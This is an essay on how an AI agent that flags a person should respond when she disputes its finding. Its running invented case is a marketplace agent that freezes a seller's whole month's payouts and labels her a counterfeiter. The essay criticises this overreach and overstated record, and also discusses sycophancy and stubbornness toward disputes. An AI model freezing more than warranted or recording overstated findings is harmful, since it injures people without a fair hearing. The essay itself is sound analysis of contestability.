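# How an AI agent should respond when the person it is acting against disputes its conclusion

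## What a dispute is, and the four ways to respond

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools such as databases, email and payment systems to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. Some tasks require the agent to judge people. It may conclude that an account is fraudulent or that an insurance policy doesn't cover a claim, and then either act on that conclusion or prepare the case for someone who will. The person concerned often objects. She may be right, lying, or mistaken about her own affairs, and the agent has to respond before anyone has established which.

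Several kinds of organisation already let software make or prepare such decisions. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has required patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, the government has invited them to use AI, and a clinician must check every denial (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials in government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing. Social networks use software to close accounts, sometimes wrongly (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic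 Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) includes lending, hiring and the detection of exam cheating among the machine-learning decisions that can change a life. Online marketplaces also police their sellers for fakes.

### The seller's case

In an invented example from such a marketplace, a woman runs a one-person shop that sells branded headphones and, as a sideline, second-hand cameras. The marketplace uses an agent to find counterfeits. The agent can read listings, buyers' complaints and sellers' documents. It can hide a listing, freeze a seller's payouts, write to the seller, add notes to the seller's account file and send a case to a team of human reviewers. It cannot close an account.

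Over nine days, four buyers complain that her headphones are fake. She charges about 30 per cent less than most other shops, and the invoice she uploaded when she joined seems to name a wholesaler that is not on the brand's list of authorised distributors. The agent concludes that she is selling counterfeits. It freezes $6,200 of payouts, everything the shop has earned that month, including its earnings from cameras. It writes "counterfeit seller" in her file and sends her a two-line notice. She replies within the hour that the agent is mistaken.

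The agent can't tell from what it has seen whether the headphones are genuine. The seller may not know either, since a wholesaler could have deceived her.

### Operator, agent and affected person

The marketplace is the operator, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The seller is the affected person, someone the agent does not work for but has flagged, denied, accused or investigated. Computer scientists tend to leave out the affected person. Their concept of an agent, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes, includes only two parties, the agent and the programmer or user who sets its objective. Agency law, the body of law about people who act for others, includes three parties, the principal, the agent and the third party. The omission does little harm with an ordinary chatbot, because the user is also the person it affects. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts this with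 an agent that modifies another person's account.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it has the date of a battle wrong. The user chose the chatbot, wants the right date, and can close the window if the answer is bad. The seller did not choose the agent and cannot take her frozen money elsewhere. Her interests also conflict with the agent's task, since she wants the freeze lifted whether or not she is guilty. But she knows things the agent does not, such as where she bought the headphones and what the wholesaler told her about them. The agent is sycophantic if it gives way to her displeasure and stubborn if it discounts good evidence because she supplied it. Both mistakes are easier to make here than with the chatbot's user.

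Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from people whose interests it should only take into account. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. The seller is in that position, but Anthropic defines a user by role in the conversation, and users are principals. If she types her objection into the marketplace's help chat, she takes the user's role while the agent is working against her. Anthropic concedes that roles can be ambiguous when a model works as an agent, asks Claude to use discernment, and expects to give more detailed guidance later. The sounder test is whose side the agent is on, because that stays the same wherever she types her objection.

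Public documents about agents rarely describe how someone in her position could contest what an agent does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 such documents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it came from general work on designing contestable AI, not tied to any running agent. The study had one main coder and covered only public documents, so some companies may have complaint routes they never described publicly. Even so, the usual design gives control to the person who delegates the task, who may not be the person who needs a remedy.

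### Finding, adverse action and record

The agent's finding is that the seller deals in counterfeits. The freeze is the adverse action it took because of that finding. The two words it left in her file are a record, which staff and other programs may rely on long after the money has moved. A dispute is any communication in which the affected person says that the finding or the adverse action is wrong. When the seller says "This is a mistake," she could mean either one.

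The finding, the freeze and the record can each be right while another is wrong. If the headphones are fake, the finding is true, but the freeze may still be excessive because it also held the income from the cameras. If they are genuine, the finding is false, but a short freeze would still be proper if a marketplace rule prescribes a short hold after four complaints. If the agent thought counterfeiting was likely and took a measured step, a record that says "counterfeit seller" overstates what it concluded, and whoever opens the file next year will not know that.

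*Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) retells a seller's post on Amazon's forum about a dispute on its UK marketplace. Buyers whom he believed to be working for a competitor complained that his goods were counterfeit. He sent invoices, and Amazon restored the listing within a few days. Three days later, it suspended his entire account, giving the same reason. He sent the invoices again and received an email clearing the product for sale, but the suspension stayed in force. The story rests mostly on the seller's word, especially the competitor's involvement. If he describes the notices accurately, Amazon dropped its objection to the product but kept the penalty on the seller.

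A decision can also be wrong in more than one sense, and Freiesleben and colleagues define each one exactly. Let *y* be 1 if a seller deals in counterfeits and 0 if she does not. A decision is normatively correct when it matches *y*. Nobody observes *y* directly, so the decision-maker works from features *x*, such as complaints, price and supplier, and acts when the probability *p*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) exceeds a threshold τ. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct. The choice of τ determines how great a risk of false accusation the decision-maker accepts.

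If τ = 0.9 and 93 of a hundred sellers with identical features sell fakes, freezing all hundred accounts is epistemically correct, but it punishes seven honest people. A real system can make further mistakes because it has only an estimate of *p* and the stored features, and either may be wrong. An honest seller can therefore have her account frozen because of a poor model, a wrong entry in her file, or bad luck under a sound procedure. An audit of the procedure might catch the poor model or the wrong entry, but the marketplace depends on hearing from the seller to discover that she was unlucky.

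### Kinds of dispute

What she writes back decides what the agent can usefully do. The table gives six possible messages, each standing for a kind of dispute.

| Kind of dispute | What the seller might write | Can the agent settle it by looking again? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | "I don't sell fakes." | Only if its own evidence turns out to contain a mistake |
| Correction of a fact | "You misread my invoice. The wholesaler is Harlow, not Harbour." | Yes, by comparing the invoice with the brand's list |
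| New evidence | "The brand checked the serial numbers last month. Ask them." | Yes, if the brand answers |
| Excuse or exception | "One carton was fake. My supplier cheated me and I refunded everyone." | The refunds, yes; whether they earn leniency, only if the rules say so |
| Challenge to the rule | "They're genuine. You punish anyone the brand hasn't authorised, and that's unfair." | No |
| Challenge to the agent's authority | "A program has no business freezing my money. Who approved this?" | Only whether the marketplace gave it the power |

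A bare denial gives no reason and nothing to check. The messages about the invoice and the serial numbers each contain a checkable claim, a statement the agent can test against a source that the seller does not control. Control matters because she could upload a forged letter from the brand, but she could hardly forge the brand's own answer to an enquiry.

The agent has to do different work when someone corrects a fact than when they supply new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call the first problem incorrect feature values and the second neglected overruling evidence. If the agent misread the invoice, it can repeat its reasoning with the right name. It never considered the serial numbers, so it has to widen its enquiry to take them into account. Freiesleben and colleagues also name another ground for reversal, predictive multiplicity, in which several equally well-supported models disagree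 about the same person. A seller could hardly raise this on her own, because she cannot run the models, but the marketplace could check for it without being asked.

The remaining kinds of dispute are about norms rather than facts. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) illustrates the difference with a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. She can challenge the bank's explanation by saying it has her figures wrong. Or she can accept the figures and challenge its justification by arguing that a fair-lending norm should override the bank's cut-off, an objection that rechecking the figures would not address.

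Excuses and exceptions fall between the two. The agent can confirm that the seller refunded her buyers, but how much the refunds count depends on the marketplace's policy, which may not cover them. In government programmes, the danger is that the system's list of factors becomes the whole standard. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports recommendations from a workshop on automated decisions by US agencies, gives the example of a benefit that the law grants for "medical necessity". An applicant must be able to show necessity using factors that the automated process left out. An agent that can weigh only the factors on its list cannot judge such a case, even if it reviews the case again.

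The Amazon seller may have run into a challenge to the rule without recognising it. Amazon's forum moderator told him that invoices may prove a product authentic, but that a brand can separately require written authorisation to sell it. A seller blocked by that requirement cannot meet it by sending more invoices.

When the dispute is about authority, the agent can check whether the marketplace gave it the power to freeze payouts, but it can't settle whether a marketplace should give a program that power. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a similar division in agency law, where the principal, here the marketplace, is responsible for managing the authority its agent appears to have.

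Real messages mix these kinds, often in one angry paragraph. An agent that classifies the whole message by its weakest sentence will miss evidence elsewhere in it, such as an invoice number.

### Contesting a decision and asking for recourse

If the seller accepts the freeze and asks what she must do to trade again, she is not disputing it. Researchers call the answer to her question recourse. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the decision was valid and shows the person what to change, whereas contesting starts from the presumption that the decision may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. For example, a rejected borrower who wants recourse may learn that she should pay off another loan first, while one who contests the rejection says that she would have repaid the loan she applied for.

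Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse aims at a future decision and contesting at a past one. They see recourse as cooperative but contesting as adversarial, because an organisation may prefer to keep its error hidden. Information that serves one purpose can be useless for the other. In their example, a model rejects a job applicant, Kenji, but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. Learning about the missing year helps him prepare to apply again, while learning about the dependence on race gives him grounds to demand that the employer revoke the rejection.

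An agent can easily answer the wrong question here. Suppose the seller writes that her headphones are genuine, and the agent replies that she may reapply once she has a letter of authorisation from the brand. The reply is polite and may be useful, but it doesn't address her claim. It also leaves her to make a change when the decision itself may be wrong.

### Pause, reconsideration, holding firm and escalation

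Diakopoulos describes an idealised course for a challenge. A person discovers the harm, asks for an explanation, considers whether to object and makes her argument. The system may then argue back, and somebody resolves the matter. He adds that in practice operators may deflect blame, withhold information or delay. Once the seller has made her argument, the agent can respond in four ways.

Pausing means suspending the adverse action while someone examines the dispute, regardless of what the agent still believes. Deciding whether to pause means deciding who should bear the burden of waiting, and that need not depend on who is probably right. The marketplace might release the $6,200 for a week because the seller has rent to pay, or keep it frozen because a counterfeiter would empty the account and disappear.

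Reconsideration is a fresh examination of the finding that could change it. In this case, the agent asks again whether the headphones are fake. Rereading the same four complaints to word a firmer refusal does not qualify, because it could not lead to a different result. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. The misread invoice could easily justify a review without overturning the decision, if the correct wholesaler is also missing from the brand's list.

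Holding firm means keeping the finding after examining the dispute and answering it. An agent that just resends the original notice is ignoring the person disputing it, not holding firm. To hold firm, the agent has to decide what it should now maintain and to whom it owes the reasons.

Escalation passes the decision to a person or body other than the agent that made the finding, without settling what they should decide. A handover can also achieve nothing. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a person who sees only the agent's summary may inherit the agent's blind spots, and that a handover after an irreversible step comes too late to prevent it.

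Because the questions differ, the agent can combine the responses. After checking the invoice and replying to the seller, it may still think the headphones are fake. It can keep that view, release the payouts for now and send the file to the human reviewers without contradicting itself. It can also hold firm about the headphones but concede that the freeze should never have covered the cameras. It can reconsider while the freeze stays in place, or pause the freeze over a weekend because no reviewer is at work until Monday.

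The seller will probably ask the marketplace to undo what it did. Huang and Grote use "revocation" similarly broadly, to cover review, correction, reconsideration or a new run of the whole procedure. An agent has to be more specific. After withdrawing the finding, it still has to release the money and remove "counterfeit seller" from the file, unless someone has built the system to do both automatically.

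## How much a denial counts as evidence

The seller will probably tell the marketplace that she doesn't sell fakes if her headphones are genuine, and she may well say the same if they are counterfeit. A bare denial carries no information only if honest sellers and counterfeiters deny equally often. If honest sellers deny more often, each denial counts slightly in the seller's favour. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount.

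The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. Let *F* be the finding that a seller deals in counterfeits and *E* a new piece of evidence. Then:

odds of *F* after *E* = odds of *F* before *E* × P(*E* | *F*) / P(*E* | not *F*)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the finding is true divided by its probability if the finding is false. A ratio above 1 supports the finding, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

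### Ten thousand sellers

In this invented example, the marketplace has 10,000 sellers, of whom 100 (1 per cent) deal in counterfeits. The agent flags 90 of those, along with 99 (1 per cent) of the 9,900 honest sellers. Of its 189 flags, 90 are right, or 48 per cent. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the agent flags only a small share of honest sellers, because honest sellers far outnumber counterfeiters. A marketplace that wanted to be 90 per cent sure before freezing an account could not freeze one on such a flag alone.

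Suppose 60 per cent of flagged counterfeiters and 80 per cent of flagged honest sellers dispute the finding. The likelihood ratio of a dispute is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so a dispute lowers the odds that the finding is right from 0.91 to 0.68, and the probability from 48 to about 41 per cent. A second denial from the same seller adds almost no evidence, because nearly all sellers who deny once, guilty or not, will deny again.

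The agent now asks for an invoice and checks it with the supplier. If 5 per cent of the guilty sellers who dispute and 70 per cent of the innocent ones can produce an invoice that the supplier confirms, the likelihood ratio is 1/14, and a confirmed invoice lowers the probability of guilt to about 5 per cent. Sellers who dispute but cannot produce such an invoice are guilty about 68 per cent of the time. The rest are honest sellers who lost the paperwork or whose wholesaler has closed.

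Most of the fall in the probability of guilt comes from the supplier's confirmation. If the agent accepted any invoice that looked right, and 60 per cent of counterfeiters could forge one, the invoice would lower the probability only from 41 to 37 per cent. A dishonest wholesaler might also confirm its own sales. If 20 per cent of counterfeiters could obtain a confirmation, the probability would fall to 16 per cent instead of 5.

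The answer depends even more on how common counterfeiting is. The table keeps every other figure fixed and changes only that base rate.

| Sellers who deal in counterfeits | Finding right after a flag | After a flag and a dispute | After a dispute with a confirmed invoice | After a dispute without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 48% | 41% | 5% | 68% |
| 5% | 83% | 78% | 20% | 92% |
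| 10% | 91% | 88% | 35% | 96% |

A marketplace seldom knows its base rate of counterfeiters, and estimating it from the marketplace's own flags can easily mislead. If the marketplace counted all 189 flagged sellers as counterfeiters, it would estimate the base rate at 1.9 per cent, nearly twice the true rate, and conclude that 63 per cent of its flags were right.

### How guilty and innocent people answer

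Real likelihood ratios for denials are hard to find, because researchers rarely know who is guilty. In *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent*, Volbert, May and colleagues (2019) asked 153 patients in German forensic hospitals, where courts send some offenders for psychiatric or addiction treatment, how they had behaved under police questioning. Ninety-five said the police had questioned them both about offences they had committed and about offences they had not. Of these, 35 per cent said they had denied an offence when guilty, and 79 per cent said they had done so when innocent. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.44, which would lower the probability that the agent's flag is correct from 48 to 29 per cent.

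The marketplace shouldn't use that number. Whether a patient was guilty is known only from the patient's own account, and each percentage counts anyone who denied at any point, often across many interviews. Police suspects also have reasons to confess. Among the patients who had truthfully confessed, 65 per cent mentioned strong evidence against them and 41 per cent hoped for a lighter sentence. A counterfeiter usually gains nothing by confessing to a marketplace, so more of the guilty will probably deny and the ratio will be closer to 1.

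Guilty sellers could even be more likely to dispute a freeze than innocent ones, since professional counterfeiters may dispute every freeze while some honest amateurs give up. If 80 per cent of the guilty and 60 per cent of the innocent disputed, a dispute would raise the probability of guilt from 48 to 55 per cent. To find out which group disputes more often, the marketplace has to test the goods of a sample of flagged sellers, including some who never replied.

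How the agent phrases its accusation also affects the ratio. Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, pooled 29 laboratory studies of mock suspects, mostly American students. Compared with direct questions, accusatorial methods, which start from a presumption of guilt, roughly tripled the odds of a false confession. Information-gathering methods multiplied the odds of a true confession by about 2.4, with no clear effect on false ones. If fewer guilty people keep denying under open questions, a denial in answer to "Where did you buy these?" should be stronger evidence than a denial in answer to a notice that has already called the seller a counterfeiter.

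### Who disputes and who gives up

An operator usually learns about its mistakes from the people who complain, and they are not a random sample. For example, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers the part of US Medicare that private insurers run. It found that people appealed only 11.5 per cent of denials that year, but insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the decisions they appealed. KFF's later brief, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, again found that appeals were rare. It put the share that succeeded at 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage and 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, the privately run part of the programme for people on low incomes.

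The 2024 figures are compatible with very different error rates. If every unappealed denial was correct, insurers were wrong in about 9 per cent of their denials. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure was about 81 per cent. Both percentages include every reversal as an error, though some reversals may have followed from new documents. Patients with strong cases or energetic doctors may also appeal more often, so the success rate among appeals is not enough to determine the error rate among all denials.

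The invented marketplace has the same problem. Of the 99 honest sellers it flags, about 20 never dispute and another 24 dispute but have no invoice that a supplier will confirm. If the marketplace reverses a flag only when it has a confirmed invoice, it will reverse 58 of its 189 flags and conclude that 31 per cent were mistakes, when in fact 52 per cent were.

On the invented figures, silence suggests guilt. It doubles the odds, because 40 per cent of the guilty stay silent and only 20 per cent of the innocent do. Even so, more than a third of the silent sellers are honest. Among Volbert and colleagues' patients, 44 per cent had stayed silent when guilty and 15 per cent when innocent, a ratio of about 3. However, the patients had typically been through more interviews when guilty, which gave them more chances to have stayed silent at least once.

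The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hale* (1975) explains why such a ratio may not carry over to another setting. Police arrested William Hale for robbery, told him he could remain silent, found $158 on him and asked where he had got it. He didn't answer. At his trial he said that his estranged wife had given him most of it, and the prosecutor made him admit that he had never told the police. The Court ruled that his silence proved little, because a suspect may not have understood the question, may be frightened, or may want to avoid incriminating someone else. It also rejected the government's argument that an innocent man would have explained himself to go free, because Hale had no reason to expect an explanation to free him.

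Under the Court's test, silence counts against someone only if objecting would have been natural. A seller who has lost $6,200 would naturally object if she had read the notice and believed somebody would read her answer. If the notice went to a disused address, or the freeze covered $12, her silence means very little. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but complained that his colleagues had no data for their generalisations about how innocent people behave, and that there was no basis for a general probability in either direction. Volbert and colleagues have since supplied some, but a marketplace would still need its own data.

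### The motive to lie

The obvious reason to discount the seller's denial is that she wants her money back. Courts call evidence from someone with a stake in the result interested testimony, and judges can easily err when they warn jurors about it. In *United States v. Gaines* (2006), police had found a handgun wedged into the back seat of a cab Prince Gaines was riding in, and he testified that it wasn't his. The trial judge told the jury that Gaines's deep personal interest in the outcome created "a motive for false testimony", and the Second Circuit vacated his conviction because of that instruction.

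The court reasoned that every defendant has an interest in the result, but only a guilty one has a motive to lie, because an innocent defendant gets what he wants by telling the truth. The judge's instruction therefore assumed the defendant's guilt, which the jury had to decide. The court did not ask juries to presume that defendants are truthful, and it accepted that they often have a motive to lie. It also quoted the Supreme Court's 1893 observation that "men may testify truthfully, although their lives hang in the balance".

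*Gaines* concerns the presumption of innocence in criminal trials, which does not bind a marketplace, but the error it identifies is also an error in probability. The calculation already includes the seller's incentive to lie. That incentive is why as many as 60 per cent of guilty sellers dispute the conclusion, and so why a denial moves the agent's estimate by only seven points. An agent that calculates 41 per cent and then discounts her denial again because she has a motive to lie counts the motive twice.

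### When someone protests too much

Many people treat a vehement denial as a sign of guilt. DeCelles, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Anger Damns the Innocent*, found this habit in both online volunteers and professionals such as fraud investigators and auditors. Many of the professionals defended it by paraphrasing the line from *Hamlet* about protesting too much, according to *Just because they're angry doesn't make them guilty* (Medical Xpress, 2021).

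In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers describe an experiment in which participants read about a man accused of armed robbery. Participants thought him guiltier when he answered angrily than calmly, and guiltiest when he stayed silent. In another experiment, the researchers gave people either an easy or a hard editing task, then accused all of them of not following the instructions and threatened to withhold a $2 bonus. Those who had done the task properly were angrier than those who hadn't. People who recalled being falsely accused also remembered more anger than those who recalled being rightly accused.

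An angry denial would be evidence of guilt only if guilty people denied more angrily than innocent ones, and these studies found the reverse. But the studies don't show that anger is a reliable sign of innocence. The bonus was trivial, much of the evidence is what people reported feeling, and a seller who was deceived will be sincerely angry about a true accusation. Guilty people can also fake anger, and would have a strong reason to if an agent rewarded it. The agent should therefore give tone very little weight.

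An agent can also check this kind of reasoning with arithmetic. Before the seller replies, the agent's probability must equal the average of the probabilities it would hold after each possible response, weighted by how likely each response is. In the invented marketplace, about 70 per cent of flagged sellers dispute, which leads to a probability of 41 per cent, and about 30 per cent stay silent, which leads to 65 per cent. The weighted average is about 48 per cent, which is where the agent began. An agent that would grow more confident whether she shouted, replied calmly or said nothing has made a mistake.

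### When two competent judges disagree

Philosophers study how much honest disagreement should affect a person's confidence by using cases of "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Almost everyone agrees that the friend who got $43 should now think the two answers about equally likely.

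Conciliatory views extend that lesson to many other disagreements, while steadfast views more often let people keep their original confidence. Christensen traces the split to a principle he calls Independence. I should not rely on the reasoning behind my own belief about a claim when I judge how much weight someone else's belief about it deserves. Otherwise I could dismiss anyone who denies the claim by arguing that it is true and she must therefore be wrong. An agent breaks the principle if it disregards the seller's denial by reasoning that she is a counterfeiter and counterfeiters lie.

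Under Independence, the agent may still consider how reliable its method is. In a second version of the restaurant case, the first friend works the sum on paper, checks it, and repeats it on a calculator, getting $43 each time. He can stay confident when his friend announces $45. Two people who took such care would almost never disagree, so something odd has happened, and he can rule out joking or drunkenness more easily for himself than for her. This reasoning doesn't rely on his answer of $43, so Independence permits it. An agent that has had the brand check the serial numbers of the seller's stock can hold firm against a bare denial on the same basis. An agent that has read one invoice once is closer to a friend who did the sum in his head.

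*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the equal weight view, the best-known conciliatory position. On this view, when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned, before thinking the question through, to being right if you disagreed in these circumstances. The circumstances may include tiredness, or how absurd each side finds the other's answer, but not the detailed reasoning in dispute.

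In his main argument, Elga imagines two people who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and who at first regard each other as equally good judges. If one of them were entitled to be 70 per cent sure that he was right each time they disagreed, he could eventually conclude that he was much the better judge, merely by assuming that his friend had made most of the errors. Elga calls that absurd. An agent would be reasoning the same way if it recorded every dispute it rejected as a correct finding and then cited that record against the next seller.

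*Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly 2006) takes the steadfast position that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement alone does not undermine their view. Kelly partly retreats from this in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, where he accepts that a mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if one colleague after another independently judges it unsound. But he still rejects giving peers' opinions equal weight. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and one peer correctly arrives at 0.2 while the other arrives at 0.8. Splitting the difference puts both at 0.5, as though the original evidence no longer mattered. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, a reasonable belief depends on both that evidence and what each person made of it.

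Christensen answers that the evidence still gives the peer who misjudged it a reason to move further, so the two are not equally rational in settling at 0.5. He adds that a peer's dissent, unlike my own opinion, is evidence that my thinking may be faulty. He compares it to taking part in a drug trial with a 50 per cent chance of having swallowed a pill that ruins one's algebra without noticeable symptoms. The participant, but not a bystander, has reason to trust his algebra less than before.

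Both points apply to the agent. Kelly is right that the file still matters. A flag based on a laboratory test of the headphones deserves more confidence than one based on a low price, but the average of 41 per cent does not distinguish between them. However, an agent that misreads the wholesaler's name may write just as confident a notice as one that reads it correctly. The agent therefore needs some outside check on its reasoning, such as its record on similar files or a source it has not yet consulted. It is less clear whether repeating the same reasoning would count. Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that Independence might exclude only the original run of reasoning, or all reasoning of that type.

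### Is the seller a peer?

The seller isn't the agent's epistemic peer in Kelly's sense, because the two have different evidence. Bogardus (2009) distinguishes between knowledge from reports and knowledge by direct acquaintance, and the seller has direct knowledge of her own purchases. If she has only the wholesaler's word that the headphones are genuine, though, she may at best have knowledge from reports about that.

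Christensen's proposed rule for revising a belief suits the seller's case better, because it does not require the two parties to be equals. How far to revise depends on three estimates, made without using the disputed reasoning: how likely the other person is to be sincere, how well informed she is, and how likely she is to have reasoned correctly. It also depends on how well grounded those estimates are. The seller is well informed about her supplier, and remembering a purchase takes little reasoning. Her sincerity is harder to estimate. The agent has to base that estimate on how flagged sellers behave in general, because basing it on the finding about her would be circular.

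Elga defines a peer differently, as someone who is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. With counterfeiting at 1 per cent, the agent is right in 41 per cent of disputes and the seller in 59 per cent, so by this definition a seller who disputes is slightly better than a peer. At 10 per cent, the agent is right in 88 per cent of disputes, so the seller falls far short of a peer, even though her intelligence and character are the same.

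If the agent has no such figures, it can use the rule Christensen prefers for disagreements with strangers, which is to revise your belief only as far as you have good reason to think the other person well placed to judge. He prefers this to revising unless you have good reason to think yourself better placed, because that rule would make you give way to a man in a foil hat who disputed everything you believe. Under Christensen's rule, the agent should revise its conclusion slightly at most when an unknown account merely denies it. If a supplier confirms what she says, the agent has a positive reason to believe her and should revise more.

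Bare denials that would each shift the agent's confidence by only a few points can together be strong evidence of a fault. Imagine that a software update leads the agent to flag 50 sellers overnight, and that either all the flags are right or the update has broken something and all are wrong. Forty sellers dispute their flags and ten stay silent. On the invented rates, each dispute multiplies the odds that the flags are right by 0.75 and each silence doubles them, so together they multiply the odds by 0.75⁴⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 1/97. As with the mathematician's colleagues, this depends on the responses being independent, and most of the effect would disappear if the sellers had copied one another's complaint.

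All of this treats the seller's words as Kelly treats another person's belief. He compares such a belief to litmus paper, because it is informative to the extent that it reliably tracks the truth. Marušić and White, who criticise the equal weight view, ask whether we can still engage with the people we disagree with as thinkers in their own right. They consider this as much an ethical question as an epistemological one. An agent could give the seller's message exactly the right weight as evidence without ever answering her.

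## Whether the affected person is owed a hearing

Under the long-standing legal principle of *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side", weighing the evidence correctly is not enough; nobody should decide a matter against a person without giving her a chance to answer. In a case that Estates Gazette reported, an English appeal judge divided the principle into fair warning of the case against the person and a fair opportunity to deal with it. In that case, Mr Hanson thought his objection was no longer before the tribunal. The chairman learned this by telephone and should have realised that there was a misunderstanding, but the matter went ahead without Mr Hanson. An AI agent could make the same mistake by proceeding against a seller who stays silent because she thinks an earlier email closed her case.

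### Two reasons to listen

In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a London board demolished a half-built house because the builder had not given the notice a statute required. The statute allowed the demolition and did not mention a hearing, but the judges required one. Chief Justice Erle saw no harm to the board in listening and several advantages, since the builder might have been able to explain the missing notice.

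Erle's reason is mainly about accuracy. Mr Justice Megarry gave a second reason in *John v. Rees and Others*, which he heard in 1968. He wrote that people resent decisions they had no opportunity to influence. In that case, a local Labour Party had split, and the national party suspended the local party's activities and demanded undertakings of loyalty from the leading dissidents, who had no chance to answer the charge against them. To people who think a hearing is a waste of time when the result is obvious, Megarry replied that the law is "strewn with examples of open and shut cases which, somehow, were not".

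Megarry gave no figures, and judges probably remember the surprising cases better than the many in which the obvious answer was right. But his argument holds even if the obvious answer is rarely wrong, as long as the decision-maker can't tell beforehand when it will be. An agent needs to hear from the affected person because it can't reliably pick out its own mistakes.

The resentment Megarry described comes from more than losing. The decision is about what the seller did, and she can give her own account of it. An agent that decides without asking for that account treats her as a thing to be classified. This second reason would still apply if hearings never improved accuracy, but it doesn't justify an empty ritual, such as a form that nobody reads, because Megarry's point was about the chance to *influence* events.

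In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), the House of Lords considered a police authority's dismissal of its chief constable without a hearing. The authority later reconsidered the dismissal, though this was little more than a formality, and he also appealed to the Home Secretary. *Due process*, Oxford University Press's case notes for law students, explains that neither step repaired the decision because he still had no opportunity to contest the material behind it. An agent has the same problem if it reruns its analysis without including the seller's side.

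### The argument for a hearing by an AI agent

Cases about builders and chief constables do not settle what a program owes anyone. The argument for extending the principle to the marketplace's agent has four premises:

1. The agent's action can do the person serious harm.
2. The agent can be wrong.
3. The person may know things that the agent does not.
4. Software can hear her cheaply.

If all four hold, refusing to hear her risks a serious injustice to save very little. They do not always hold.

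The freeze harms the seller even though it is temporary, because it takes a month's income. Megarry regarded suspension as expulsion for a limited time and applied the same rules to both. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), about a man who wanted a boxing manager's licence, he distinguished people who lose something they already have from people who apply for something new. He gave new applicants the least protection and placed people with reason to expect a renewal between the two groups. An Estates Gazette article on planning law calls this the best analysis of the field.

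By that scheme, freezing a seller's money calls for a hearing, while turning away a new seller may not. The scheme protects people who have come to rely on something, but this only roughly matches how much they stand to lose. A Medicare patient whose insurer refuses a procedure counts as an applicant, like the new seller, yet may lose far more than a seller whose money is frozen. An agent would do better to consider the size of the loss. If it hides one listing for an hour, it owes the seller little more than a way to complain.

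Some steps also come too early to need a hearing. In *Wiseman v Borneman*, taxpayers complained that a tribunal had refused to show them the tax authority's reply to their case. The tribunal was deciding only whether there was enough of a case to proceed, and the House of Lords found no unfairness. One judge described natural justice as "fair play in action", whose requirements depend on the circumstances. On that reasoning, the agent may send a file to the human reviewers without asking the seller first, provided they hear her before deciding, but this does not justify imposing the freeze without asking her first.

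**Error.** Nobody denies that the agent can be wrong. If it rarely is, fewer people need a hearing, but the operator can't tell from the error rate who they are. It also matters whether a hearing would expose the mistakes, which depends on the next premise.

**Knowledge.** The seller knows where she bought the headphones and can explain facts that look suspicious to an outsider. *Contestability*, a set of lecture slides by Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes a real case in which Michigan refused welfare benefits to Walter Barry and others because a database wrongly listed outstanding felony warrants. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the state had denied them due process. The premise is weaker if the wholesaler deceived the seller, though her purchase records might still help.

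**Cost.** Reading a message and comparing an invoice with a list costs a program almost nothing. Getting an answer from a supplier takes longer, and a human reviewer's time costs more again. The invented marketplace allows a rough calculation. Of its 189 flagged sellers, about 133 dispute the finding, 79 of them honest and 54 guilty. If the agent releases everyone whose invoice a supplier confirms, it releases on average 55.4 honest sellers and 2.7 counterfeiters. Let *H* be the harm of keeping one honest seller frozen, *G* the harm of releasing one counterfeiter, and *c* the cost of hearing one dispute. Hearings do more good than harm when:

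55.4*H* − 2.7*G* > 133*c*

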